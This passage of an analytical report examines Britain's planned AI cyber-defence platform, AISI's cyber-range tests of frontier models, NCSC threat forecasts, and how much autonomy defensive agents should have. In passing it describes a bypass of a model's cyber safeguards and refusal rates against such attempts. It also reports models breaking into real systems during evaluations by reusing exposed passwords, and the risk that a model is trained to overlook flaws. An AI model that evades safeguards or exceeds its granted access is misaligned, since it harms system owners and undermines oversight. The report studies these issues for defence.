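Safety rules have caused trouble too. To settle the June dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also catches harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and these then go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A hospital's security team could therefore find its tool less useful overnight because of a dispute it had no part in.

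Tuncdogan also worries about exposing sensitive code to a supplier. A model must read software's code to look for flaws in it, and sometimes it needs plans of the whole system. The supplier's security, staff, backups and even its next owner then become matters of British national security. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has said that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Irving was talking about the models, not customers' data, but if companies cannot protect their most valuable property from a foreign intelligence service, it would be rash to assume that the source code of a British weapons system is safer with them.

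Tuncdogan proposes a cyber platform that Britain controls and that can use many models. It would send less sensitive work to whichever commercial model performs best, and keep secret work on open-weight or British models running locally. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it up, so anyone can run it on their own computers. The platform would log everything, and could divide work so that no single supplier saw all of it.

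### One ordinary job and one secret one

Suppose a council wants to check the code behind its page of bin collection times. An official marks the code as ordinary. The platform strips out passwords and server addresses, so the council discloses very little. It then sends the code to the commercial model that has done best on similar code and keeps a record of what it sent. The model reports two flaws and drafts a fix for each, which the council's engineer tests and installs. If the supplier drops out halfway through, the platform sends the remaining code to the next best model.

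An electricity company might want to check the software that opens and closes circuit breakers at its substations. The platform would keep this code in a data centre with no outside connection and have a local model check it there. No foreign company would read the code, and no foreign government could stop the work. But the local model may miss a flaw that a better model would have found, and the company would have no way of knowing. A hostile state that bought the same equipment could examine it with the better model.

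So the platform would use its weaker models on the software where a missed flaw could do the most damage. As a partial answer, Tuncdogan suggests that organisations using commercial tools could run the local models on the same work and send cleaned-up comparisons to bodies such as the NCSC and AISI. If the local models kept missing one class of flaw in ordinary code, the electricity company could have human experts look for that class in the secret code. This would help a good deal, but it would take a lot of scarce expertise, and secret systems may have flaws that never appear in ordinary ones.

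Sorting the work by sensitivity is also harder than it looks, because the official who marks each job sees only one at a time. One council's unpatched server is hardly a secret, but a list of every unpatched server in local government would be very useful to an attacker.

Being able to switch supplier offers less protection if all the suppliers answer to the same government. The September order reportedly applied to American AI companies generally. In June, while Anthropic's models were unavailable, Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A platform that can choose between Anthropic and OpenAI is well protected against a price rise but has little protection against US government restrictions, so it needs at least one model that Washington cannot withdraw.

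It may make sense to divide the work by how much harm an interruption would do, as well as by secrecy. If a water company had used Mythos 5 for both its red and blue agents in June, it would have lost them for 19 days. Pausing the red agent's search for old flaws would have been a nuisance, but without the blue agent the company would have had no automatic way to contain an intruder. That is a good reason to use a local model for containment even when the data are ordinary. Containment could probably also be done by a less capable model, since cutting off an infected machine is easier than finding an obscure flaw.

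### What weaker models would cost

The case against British control is that it could leave defenders with worse tools than attackers have. If a domestic model finds 70 of the 100 flaws in a power company's software, an attacker with a better model could find up to 30 that the defenders missed. Tristan Shortland, chief technology officer of the IT company Infinity Group, told SC Media UK that "sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability". Tuncdogan accepts much of this. Britain has no spare capacity to compete with the largest companies in everything from chips to finished models, and the government itself expects sovereign computing power to be the smallest part of the national total.

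How much defenders would lose depends on how far the models they can run themselves lag behind the leading ones. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written after the June cut-off, found that the gap had narrowed sharply and that some open-weight models were closing in on the leaders in cyber tests. Closed models were still better at the hardest work, reasoning through how to exploit a flaw. Estimates usually put open-weight models some months behind, though RUSI cautions that the evidence for this is disputed.

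In a small direct comparison in its review of the Amazon report, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it wanted to show that the bypass had revealed nothing special. The flaws were also easy enough for much weaker models to find. In the same post, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. The comparison suggests that open-weight models can do routine defensive work, but it does not show how well they would do on the circuit breakers.

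A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. An assumed six-month lag would make the leading model about 2.8 times as capable as a local one at the four-month doubling time that AISI estimated in April, and about 1.7 times as capable at the earlier eight-month doubling time. These ratios are weak evidence of how many flaws a model would miss, but a government that accepts AISI's estimate should worry more about the lag than it would have a year ago.

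However, a local model does not have to match Mythos to detect a factory password or a forgotten account. For that kind of work, uninterrupted access to a model probably matters more than how capable it is.

Many of the best open-weight models come from China, which makes them an awkward choice for secret British work. A Chinese model running in a sealed British data centre could not send code to Beijing, and nobody outside could switch it off. But its developer might have trained it to overlook certain flaws, which would be very hard to detect. Ministers would also find it difficult to defend using a Chinese model, because as recently as August they were considering a ban on risky vendors in essential services.

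A British model would avoid that problem. A group that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced in June that it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI. Thales UK belongs to a French company, so even this group is not wholly British-owned. The more serious doubt is whether it could build a frontier model, since its American rivals can spend much more.

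### Who has agreed to help

No AI company appears to have publicly agreed to build Cyber Shield, and neither the government nor any company has published terms. Digital Watch reported in May that the Cabinet Office had approached AI companies since Jarvis's speech, but did not name them. In July the NCSC was still looking for AI partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Private talks may well have gone further, but outsiders cannot tell whether the companies would give the government a discount, a say over safety filters, or a promise of continued service during a dispute with Washington.

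Anthropic has made much more specific commitments to the US government. In its June post, it promised American officials expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside officials, dedicated teams for shared priorities and a significant amount of computing power. This is close to what Jarvis asked for in Glasgow. A presidential order of 2 June also provides for the US government to preview the most capable models before any other partner, on a voluntary basis. British defenders should therefore expect to get access after the US government, even when relations are good.

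Some British organisations have access to restricted models, but through separate arrangements. AISI tests the models before release, apart from the gap in September. Hale (2026) reported on 10 June, in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*, that BT, which runs much of the country's telephone and broadband network, was the first British company to join the project publicly. Others may have joined without saying so. The export controls came two days after Hale's report. Joining does not commit BT or Anthropic to a national programme.

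Government departments have also been using frontier AI. In October the Cabinet Office reported that two pilots had helped find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and it plans to extend the pilots. Another interruption would do more harm as departments come to rely more on these tools.

A shortage of computing power may limit British access even without a political dispute. In the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. One apparent reason was concern that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the US government and more customers.

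### Small British firms

Jarvis invited "UK innovators" along with the leading AI companies, but the two groups would not compete on equal terms. A company with 20 staff can't lend the NCSC a team of engineers for a year while it waits for a contract, as a large supplier can. It may also have to pay for security clearances and rent its model from a business that sells a rival product. If it has no access to restricted models, its scanner will find fewer flaws than one from a Glasswing partner. Once the NCSC has built and tested its agents around one supplier's model, changing to another means testing them all again, which operators of live networks will be reluctant to do.

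In a report on the government's digital services, the science committee called for a "period of over-correction" to end dependence on a few big suppliers, with compulsory new competitions for contracts, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. It also urged ministers to use the break clause in the NHS's data contract with Palantir, an American company. Cyber Shield has no published contracts yet, so the worry that large firms will crowd out small ones is still a prediction, but preventing lock-in before the first contract is much cheaper than escaping it later.

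The government set aside £25 million in the Budget for a challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies. Sovereign AI, a state body that backs British AI firms, is also running a £100 million competition in which it acts as an early customer, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. One of its challenges, run with the NCSC, is for technology that tests the security of AI agents and helps organisations manage their risks. Cyber Shield will need this technology, and a small firm can provide it without owning a frontier model. Open standards for the federated agents could help even more, because a water company could then buy its agent from a small supplier and still connect it to other organisations' agents.

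### The "AI sovereignty plan"

The £1.1 billion "AI sovereignty plan" that SC Media UK wrote about in September appears to be the AI Hardware Plan under another name, since the main figures match those ministers published on 8 June. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, £750 million is for a national AI supercomputer, including £400 million for chips. Of that £400 million, £150 million is an advance commitment to buy novel chips from start-ups and British designers. The £1.1 billion also includes private money, according to the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan*.

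The plan is about chips and computing power, and is only indirectly connected to cyber defence. Local models need chips, so more British computing capacity would make it easier to train them. But the electricity company's code would have to run in a secure data centre, and probably not on a national supercomputer shared with outside researchers. A new supercomputer also would not have kept Mythos 5 running in June, because Anthropic controls the model wherever the chips are.

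## How far AI has changed cyber attacks

Jarvis justified the national system in April by saying that AI was automating attacks and finding flaws in critical systems faster than any human team could patch them. Ministers and officials have supported this claim with test results, incident counts and forecasts, sometimes in the same speech. The test results are strong evidence, and have become much stronger since April. The incident counts are almost no help in judging what AI has done, and the forecasts are based mainly on the test results.

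### Mythos in AISI's tests

AISI measures models' hacking ability in two ways. In a "capture the flag" challenge, a model has to break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence across a simulated network of many machines, as a real intruder would. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers both.

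Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Its more important result was on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

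AISI described the results as "continued improvement" on the challenges and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks. This difference may explain why Ofcom called Mythos incrementally more capable, while ministers, describing the same evaluation, had called it "substantially" more capable.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI directed Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. The range had no defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the model was still improving when it reached AISI's spending limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might have done better.

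Mythos failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system and is therefore the more relevant test for a power station. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office IT, so the failure is poor evidence about whether it can attack industrial equipment. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck.

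In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI checked whether Mythos was as big an advance as Anthropic had suggested. It combined about fifteen public tests into one index and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these tests measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was a big advance at finding flaws, the ability Jarvis talked about.

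### The thousands of zero-days

Jarvis told the conference that Mythos had "autonomously found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities across major operating systems". Anthropic's public ledger reasonably supports the number, at least by the autumn. By 2 November, outside security firms had confirmed about 6,000 findings, 94% of those they had reviewed.

Human reviewers could hardly have checked thousands of findings by the time Jarvis spoke in April, about two weeks after Project Glasswing launched. The outside firms have averaged roughly 900 a month since the launch. Even if the reviewers had started early, he was probably relying on a count of what the model had flagged. The 94% may also be too high for the findings that nobody has reviewed, since Anthropic had reason to send out the most promising ones first. The curl project, for example, had rejected most of the reports it had judged.

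Jarvis's claim that the flaws were "across major operating systems" is harder to support. The ledger covers many kinds of open-source software and includes findings from more than one Anthropic model. It could include flaws in Linux but not in Windows, whose code only Microsoft and those it permits can search. So Jarvis was roughly right about the scale but oversimplified where the flaws were. His remark that some had gone unnoticed for over two decades fits Epoch AI's finding that Mythos detected subtle bugs that had survived for many years in heavily tested software.

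In April 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded about 2.4 times as many serious flaws as their 2025 baseline, and in May about 3.6 times as many. Some of the rise may reflect money rather than ability, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. The start-up AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a million lines of code, but the result weakens the case that this kind of discovery began with Mythos.

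Reports from companies that used Mythos were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated it as good as elite human researchers, though Mythos found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

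AI's progress in exploiting flaws probably matters more to attackers than any progress in finding them. Public databases already list hundreds of thousands of flaws, many of which organisations have not yet patched. An attacker who can easily turn those flaws into working attacks has little need for new ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that in a much harder test, two OpenAI models took over a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

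The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security. Its defences include separate networks for office work, administration and research, a special computer for administrators, and automatic protection against malicious software (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI told the models to gain administrator control of the research systems and left them to work out how.

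| Range | What it simulates | Defences | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company network | Weak, with no defenders | Mythos solved it in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version in 6 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | No active defenders | Mythos failed in April, and the newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | A research company's network | Hardened, but with no staff to respond | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

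Luck is unlikely to explain these results. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which would be surprising if its true success rate on this network were below about 78%. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), AISI spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

AISI also says the models did original security research. They formed theories about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges.

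Each success in the test cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At these prices, an attacker can afford to fail most of the time. For example, if a gang spent $168 on each of 1,000 companies and took over a hypothetical 2% of them, it would pay $8,400 per network, which is small compared with a typical ransom demand. This figure leaves out the cost of getting a first foothold in each company, which AISI provided for free.

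The attacks are slower than Jarvis's phrase "machine-speed threat" suggests. Zorz gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median run as 15.4 hours, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If a median run started at 6pm on a Friday, the model would gain control at about 9.24am on Saturday. Security staff on duty overnight would have plenty of chances to stop it, but a company whose IT team had gone home for the weekend would not find out until Monday.

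This is a different argument for AI defence from the one Jarvis made. At these speeds, people could react in time if they noticed an attack, but many organisations have nobody watching at night. An agent that kept watch and woke an engineer would help a lot, even if it couldn't change anything itself. Models will probably get faster, though, and attackers may need less time once they have a technique they can reuse elsewhere.

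### What Zero Energy leaves out

Several features of the test made the models' job easier. A set-up mistake gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords. AISI had to switch off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked the patches released since September. There were no human or AI defenders. According to KBY Technologies, AISI cautioned that the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network.

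Other features of the test make real companies look safer than they are. Zero Energy had no forgotten accounts or very old servers, while most large organisations have plenty of both. It also had no cloud services, on which most organisations now depend, and it is hard to say whether leaving them out makes real companies look more or less safe. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, more money or a human guide could improve the results.

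In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy has stronger protections than The Last Ones but still lacks both. Cyber Shield is supposed to provide them, so the Zero Energy test can't show how an AI attacker would fare against monitoring and response.

Scoring a range only as solved or unsolved can also make progress look more sudden than it was. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found a large but less dramatic advance on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rates rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are evidently rough. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges.

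AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, whereas ordinary customers get a restricted version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a request and try again, but a long break-in requires the model's help many times, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The AISI results are therefore a better guide to what an attacker could do with a stolen or unrestricted copy than to what a criminal can do today with a subscription.

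Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company had rated earlier models one level lower, at "High".

### What attackers have done

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), the NCSC received 1,727 reports of possible incidents in the year to August 2025. It gave support in 429 cases and classed 204 of them as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. These figures do not include a count of incidents that involved AI.

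The government has nonetheless used these figures in its case about AI. Its July statement on the Cyber Resilience Pledge, which appears in IFA Magazine's *Businesses sign up to Govt’s Cyber Resilience Pledge*, gives the rise from 89 to 204 just before a passage on how AI helps attackers. The government says AI lets them work at a speed and scale "that would have been impossible even a year ago". A year before the statement was July 2025, when the period covered by the 204 figure was nearly over, so by the government's own dating the new abilities arrived too late to explain the increase. Older AI tools may have contributed a little, for instance by writing better phishing emails.

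Martin's account of the Annual Review 2026, which covers the following year, includes no new total to compare with the 204. The best substitute is Horne's April figure of four a week, which would mean almost no change.

Horne estimated in June that about 75% of incidents affecting critical infrastructure were linked to states, but that estimate doesn't cover the use of AI either. If anything, it slightly weakens the argument that AI lets unskilled people attack critical systems, because hostile states already had skilled hackers. AI could still help those hackers attack more targets at once.

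A reliable count of AI-assisted attacks may never exist. Investigators can usually see which account an intruder used and what they copied, but not whether a person or a model typed the commands. A phishing email written by AI looks like one written by somebody with good English. The clearest evidence tends to come from AI companies, which can see what customers ask their models to do. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Claude carried out most of the campaign, people stepped in at a few important decisions, and only a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Nobody can see this much about attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.

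AI models have also broken into real systems without any criminal's help. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These were tests that went wrong, so they should not count as attacks, but they show that the models can break into real systems as well as those of imaginary companies. They also suggest that a capable model will take an easy route if one is available, as human intruders do.

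### More flaws, and the same share exploited

The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that over 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, more than double the 2025 total. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The surge in reported flaws is a sign that AI is transforming cyber security, as officials say, but mostly on the defenders' side. Security researchers and software makers report most of these flaws so that somebody can fix them, while attackers keep the flaws they find secret. The total is therefore a better measure of how hard defenders are looking than of how dangerous attackers have become.

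If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4% while the total doubles, the number exploited also doubles. On these figures, it would have risen from at most about 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 by mid-November 2026, leaving hospitals with more flaws to patch quickly.

Even so, attackers may not have launched twice as many attacks. VulnCheck counts a flaw once whether criminals used it against one company or ten thousand, and a gang that now uses six flaws instead of three may break into the same number of companies. In September Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches, and in November officials said much the same about exploitation. Both counts also lag behind events, because some intruders go unnoticed for months and attackers have had little time to use the flaws that researchers reported in the autumn.

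### How the NCSC's forecast changed

In June the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. According to RUSI, the NCSC's Horne said that month that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, across critical infrastructure. As of July, the NCSC had still not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real system.

In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave a more pessimistic view. He argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep pace. He based this on the nature of the work, not on any new wave of attacks.

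The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), published in the autumn, sets out the agency's full view of current trends and the threat to 2028. On 3 November the agency issued a public warning headlined "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The judgement in the Annual Review was narrower, and Martin reports that the agency thought it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure would use AI-powered malware by 2028. It also expected China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then.

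British intelligence assessors use a standard scale, on which "likely" means roughly 55% to 75% and "highly likely" roughly 80% to 90%. The NCSC gave its November forecast a higher probability than its June forecast, but this doesn't necessarily mean it had changed its mind, because the two forecasts are about different things. A single ransomware attack on one water company could fulfil the November forecast if the malware used AI in some way, while the June forecast requires attacks at scale across several sectors.

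In November the officials' main new evidence was the surge in flaws that software makers were finding and fixing. Their review predicted that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the network and can monitor it and decide what counts as normal behaviour. This prediction seems to contradict Chismon, but he was writing about what defenders can do now, and the review added that the advantage "is not a given".

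*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, changed the NCSC's language again. The NCSC now considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or the stricter Cyber Assessment Framework. It did not give the proportion, which could be large, since three quarters of businesses do not report having controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas. Haigh, who wrote the paper, had also co-written the July case for Cyber Shield and has a programme to promote, but the new evidence came from AISI's Zero Energy test, published the same day.

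Haigh warned in the post that the test results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", according to KBY Technologies, which also says the NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable. A month earlier, the agency had predicted what attackers would do by 2028. Now it described what the models could probably already do. It based this on a test result and did not cite any new attack by criminals or a hostile state.

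The NCSC changed its advice more sharply than its forecast. It told organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and that they should patch systems connected to the internet "within hours (rather than days)". Cyber Essentials, the standard that the government is asking companies to require of their suppliers, allows 14 days to patch serious flaws, so a supplier could meet it and still patch far more slowly than the NCSC now advises.

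The agency also expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027, since AISI's work suggests they trail the leading models by four to six months. Anyone could then run such a model privately, with no company to refuse a request or close an account. This should help settle why attacks have not risen with the models' abilities. If safeguards and restricted access have been holding attackers back, attacks should increase noticeably once the open models catch up. The increase may be much smaller if attackers have not needed AI because weak passwords and unpatched servers were easy to find.

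## Whether AI agents can be trusted to change live networks

The main reason to doubt that Cyber Shield's agents can keep up with attackers is that defenders can tolerate far fewer mistakes. A criminal can make money with an AI that breaks into only two companies out of 100, but a hospital would soon switch off an AI that got two out of 100 network changes wrong. The best statement of this problem comes from inside the NCSC.

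### Chismon's argument

NCSC official Dave Chismon began his pessimistic September forecast with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical, while "all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker wants to know whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection, and the answer is usually clear because the exploit either runs or fails. AI is good at such tasks because it can try something, check the result and try again.

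The defender's problems are "political" in the sense of office politics. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists some of the NCSC's examples, such as finding a time to install patches, winning approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break, and getting a budget to replace an old server, which an AI agent can't approve itself.

Chismon also argued that defensive work "doesn't always have a clear success state", as Martin reported, and that defenders have to experiment on the systems they are protecting. A patch might take down the VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use to work from home. Chismon wrote that a botched defence that stops the company's IT would look much like an attack to some board members, except that they could shout at the defenders. He concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

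Pairing red and blue agents partly answers him. After the blue agent closes a hole, the red agent can try the same attack again, and if it fails, that is a fairly clear sign that the fix worked. But this test shows only that the hole is closed. If the change also stopped the pharmacy from printing labels, nobody might notice until the pharmacy opens.

He also said organisations can start now with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts. For anything more ambitious, the NCSC suggests judging the risk by the automation's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A bad summary reaches one analyst, who can discard it, but a bad firewall rule might affect every ward in a hospital and may be difficult to undo if it has also cut off the engineer. According to Heaton, tasks are safest when the tool advises a person, covers a limited set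 of systems, and does nothing that is hard to undo.

Chismon acknowledged that nobody has yet made autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. This admission comes from an agency that is building Cyber Shield, and it should count for more than similar doubts from companies with something to sell. He wrote that organisations "cannot risk just waiting for agentic defence to roll in and protect them".

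He also said the NCSC would soon publish a research agenda called "AI for Cyber Defence". In October the NCSC announced the AI chapter of its research problem book, which may be that agenda under another name. Another research agenda, *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, in the online library of the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that technical robustness, trust between operators and agents, and governance remain underdeveloped.

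### Five degrees of autonomy

In its August advice on AI agents, the NCSC told organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, DIGIT reported. Some agents only make suggestions, while others make decisions on live systems with little or no human involvement.

Suppose that at three in the morning a hospital's agent notices an administrator's account logging into servers it has never used before.

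If the agent is only allowed to find problems, it records the logins and the security team reads about them at eight. The agent can't break anything, but any intruder will have had five hours to act.

If it is also allowed to *recommend* a response, the team finds a note advising them to disable the account, with the evidence attached. This might save half an hour of investigation, but busy staff may accept a bad recommendation without checking it.

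An agent that can *act after approval* phones the engineer on call, who checks the evidence and agrees. The account is disabled within perhaps twenty minutes, and a person is responsible for the decision. But approval works badly in large numbers. At one minute each, 10,000 approvals a day would take 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people, who would probably stop reading the requests within hours. The NCSC warns, in a summary of its advice on agents that New Business reposted, that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can meaningfully review.

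To let the agent *act within preset limits*, the hospital decides in advance that the agent may disable any single account for up to an hour, except those on a protected list. The agent can then act in seconds, and a mistake locks one administrator out for an hour at most. The harm could be much worse if somebody forgot to put the drug cabinets' account on the list, so the hospital is trusting the people who wrote the limits.

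An agent that can *act freely* might isolate the servers, change every password or shut down the whole network. It could stop an attack that nobody foresaw when setting limits, but it could also mistake a contractor's overnight maintenance for an attack and force the hospital to close.

Sensible limits on an agent depend on which machine it would cut off. If wrongly cutting off an office laptop costs £200, and letting an intruder spread costs £2 million, the agent should cut the laptop off whenever the chance of a real attack is above about one in 10,000. If wrongly cutting off the operating theatres' network costs £1 million, the chance has to be above one in three. These thresholds assume that cutting off the machine always stops the intruder, and money is a crude measure of harm to patients. Chismon's rule that a person should weigh each action makes sense for the operating theatres, but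 applying it to the laptop would mostly give the intruder more time.

Official statements on Cyber Shield have been vague about how much autonomy ministers want the tools to have. The latest substantial one, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), does not say how far the tools will act without human oversight, as Stan noted.

| Date in 2026 | What officials said the system would do | Degree of autonomy |
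|---|---|---|
| April | Jarvis: "autonomously identifying and addressing vulnerabilities" | Acting without approval, with no mention of limits |
| July | The NCSC, as Computer Weekly reported it: significant real-time changes, within parameters set by owners, government bodies or regulators | Acting within preset limits |
| October | HM Treasury: "use agentic AI to improve the UK's cyber defences" | Not stated |
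| November | NCSC: "agentic detection, analysis and response" | Not stated |

The July outline is the most detailed official statement, and it proposes agents that act within preset limits. No official statement commits the government to agents that act freely. There is also little public evidence that the government has tried anything beyond the lower degrees of autonomy. The Cabinet Office said the two pilots in government departments "helped" to fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, so engineers may well have made every change themselves.

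### Ten faulty changes a day

If Cyber Shield's agents made 10,000 changes a day across the country and got 99.9% of them right, they would still make ten faulty changes a day, or 3,650 a year.

Suppose also that each faulty change takes down one system, and that an engineer needs four hours to find the change and undo it. The agents then cause 40 hours of lost service a day.

Testing each change on a copy of the system first might catch eight of the ten faults. With automatic rollback, the agent also checks the system after each change and restores the old version if something has stopped working. Rollback might take six minutes and succeed nine times out of ten, with an engineer handling the remaining cases.

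| Safeguards | Faulty changes that reach live systems each day | Hours of lost service each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 |
| Testing | 2 | 8 |
| Rollback | 10 | 4.9 |
| Both | 2 | About 1 |

Together, the two safeguards cut the harm by about 98%, although they don't make the agents more reliable. Most of the remaining hour comes from the few faults that rollback misses. An operator choosing between two agents should therefore consider both how often each makes mistakes and how well it can undo them.

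The table treats failures among the 10,000 changes as independent, but a national system would often send the same change to many machines. If each day's 10,000 changes were all the same new firewall rule, nothing would go wrong on 999 days out of 1,000. About once every three years, all 10,000 machines would fail together. The average would still be ten failures a day, but a country copes much better with ten broken machines every day than with 10,000 on one morning, when there would be far too few engineers to fix them in four hours.

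Staged release is the usual protection against this. The agents send the rule to 100 machines, wait an hour, and send it to the other 9,900 only if the first 100 still work. A fault that appears within the hour affects only 1% of the machines. However, the other 9,900 stay exposed for an hour longer, and waiting an hour won't catch a fault that appears only when the payroll runs at the end of the month.

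A rollback failed in July 2024, in a case that involved no AI agent. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. The company withdrew the update in under two hours, but many of the computers could no longer start properly and so couldn't receive the rollback. Engineers had to repair them by hand.

### Industrial control systems

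All three safeguards are weaker in industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Ministers particularly want to protect these systems.

Testing a change safely requires a realistic copy of the system. A hospital can copy a server in an afternoon, but a power company rarely has a spare turbine, and a simulation won't include quirks of the real equipment, such as a valve that sticks slightly. Staged release tries a change on a small share of similar machines first, which isn't possible at a power station with only two turbines. Rollback can restore the old settings, but it can't repair a pump that ran dry or recover untreated water that has already been released.

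Suppose testing for this equipment catches only three faults in ten, rollback works half the time, and recovery by hand takes a day. Each faulty change an agent proposes would then cause an average of 8.4 hours of lost service, compared with about six minutes in the office example with both safeguards. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, but each mistake causes more than 80 times as much lost service at the power station.

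It is also harder to show that the agent is reliable. To be 95% confident that it makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 changes, engineers would need to see it make about 3,000 in a row without an error. If the agent is as reliable as hoped, office systems making 10,000 changes a day could supply that many in less than a day, but a chemical plant that allowed 30 changes a year would need 100 years. Results from other plants would help only if their equipment were similar, and each new version of the underlying model would arguably restart the count.

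Agents can still be useful in industrial plants. An agent can read the network traffic and warn an operator without touching the controls, and it can change settings on the office computers through which many intruders arrive. Blocking an outside connection to a pump is usually much safer than changing the software that runs the pump. But for some years, operators probably can't responsibly let agents change the controls themselves without human approval.

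### The joint guidance on agents

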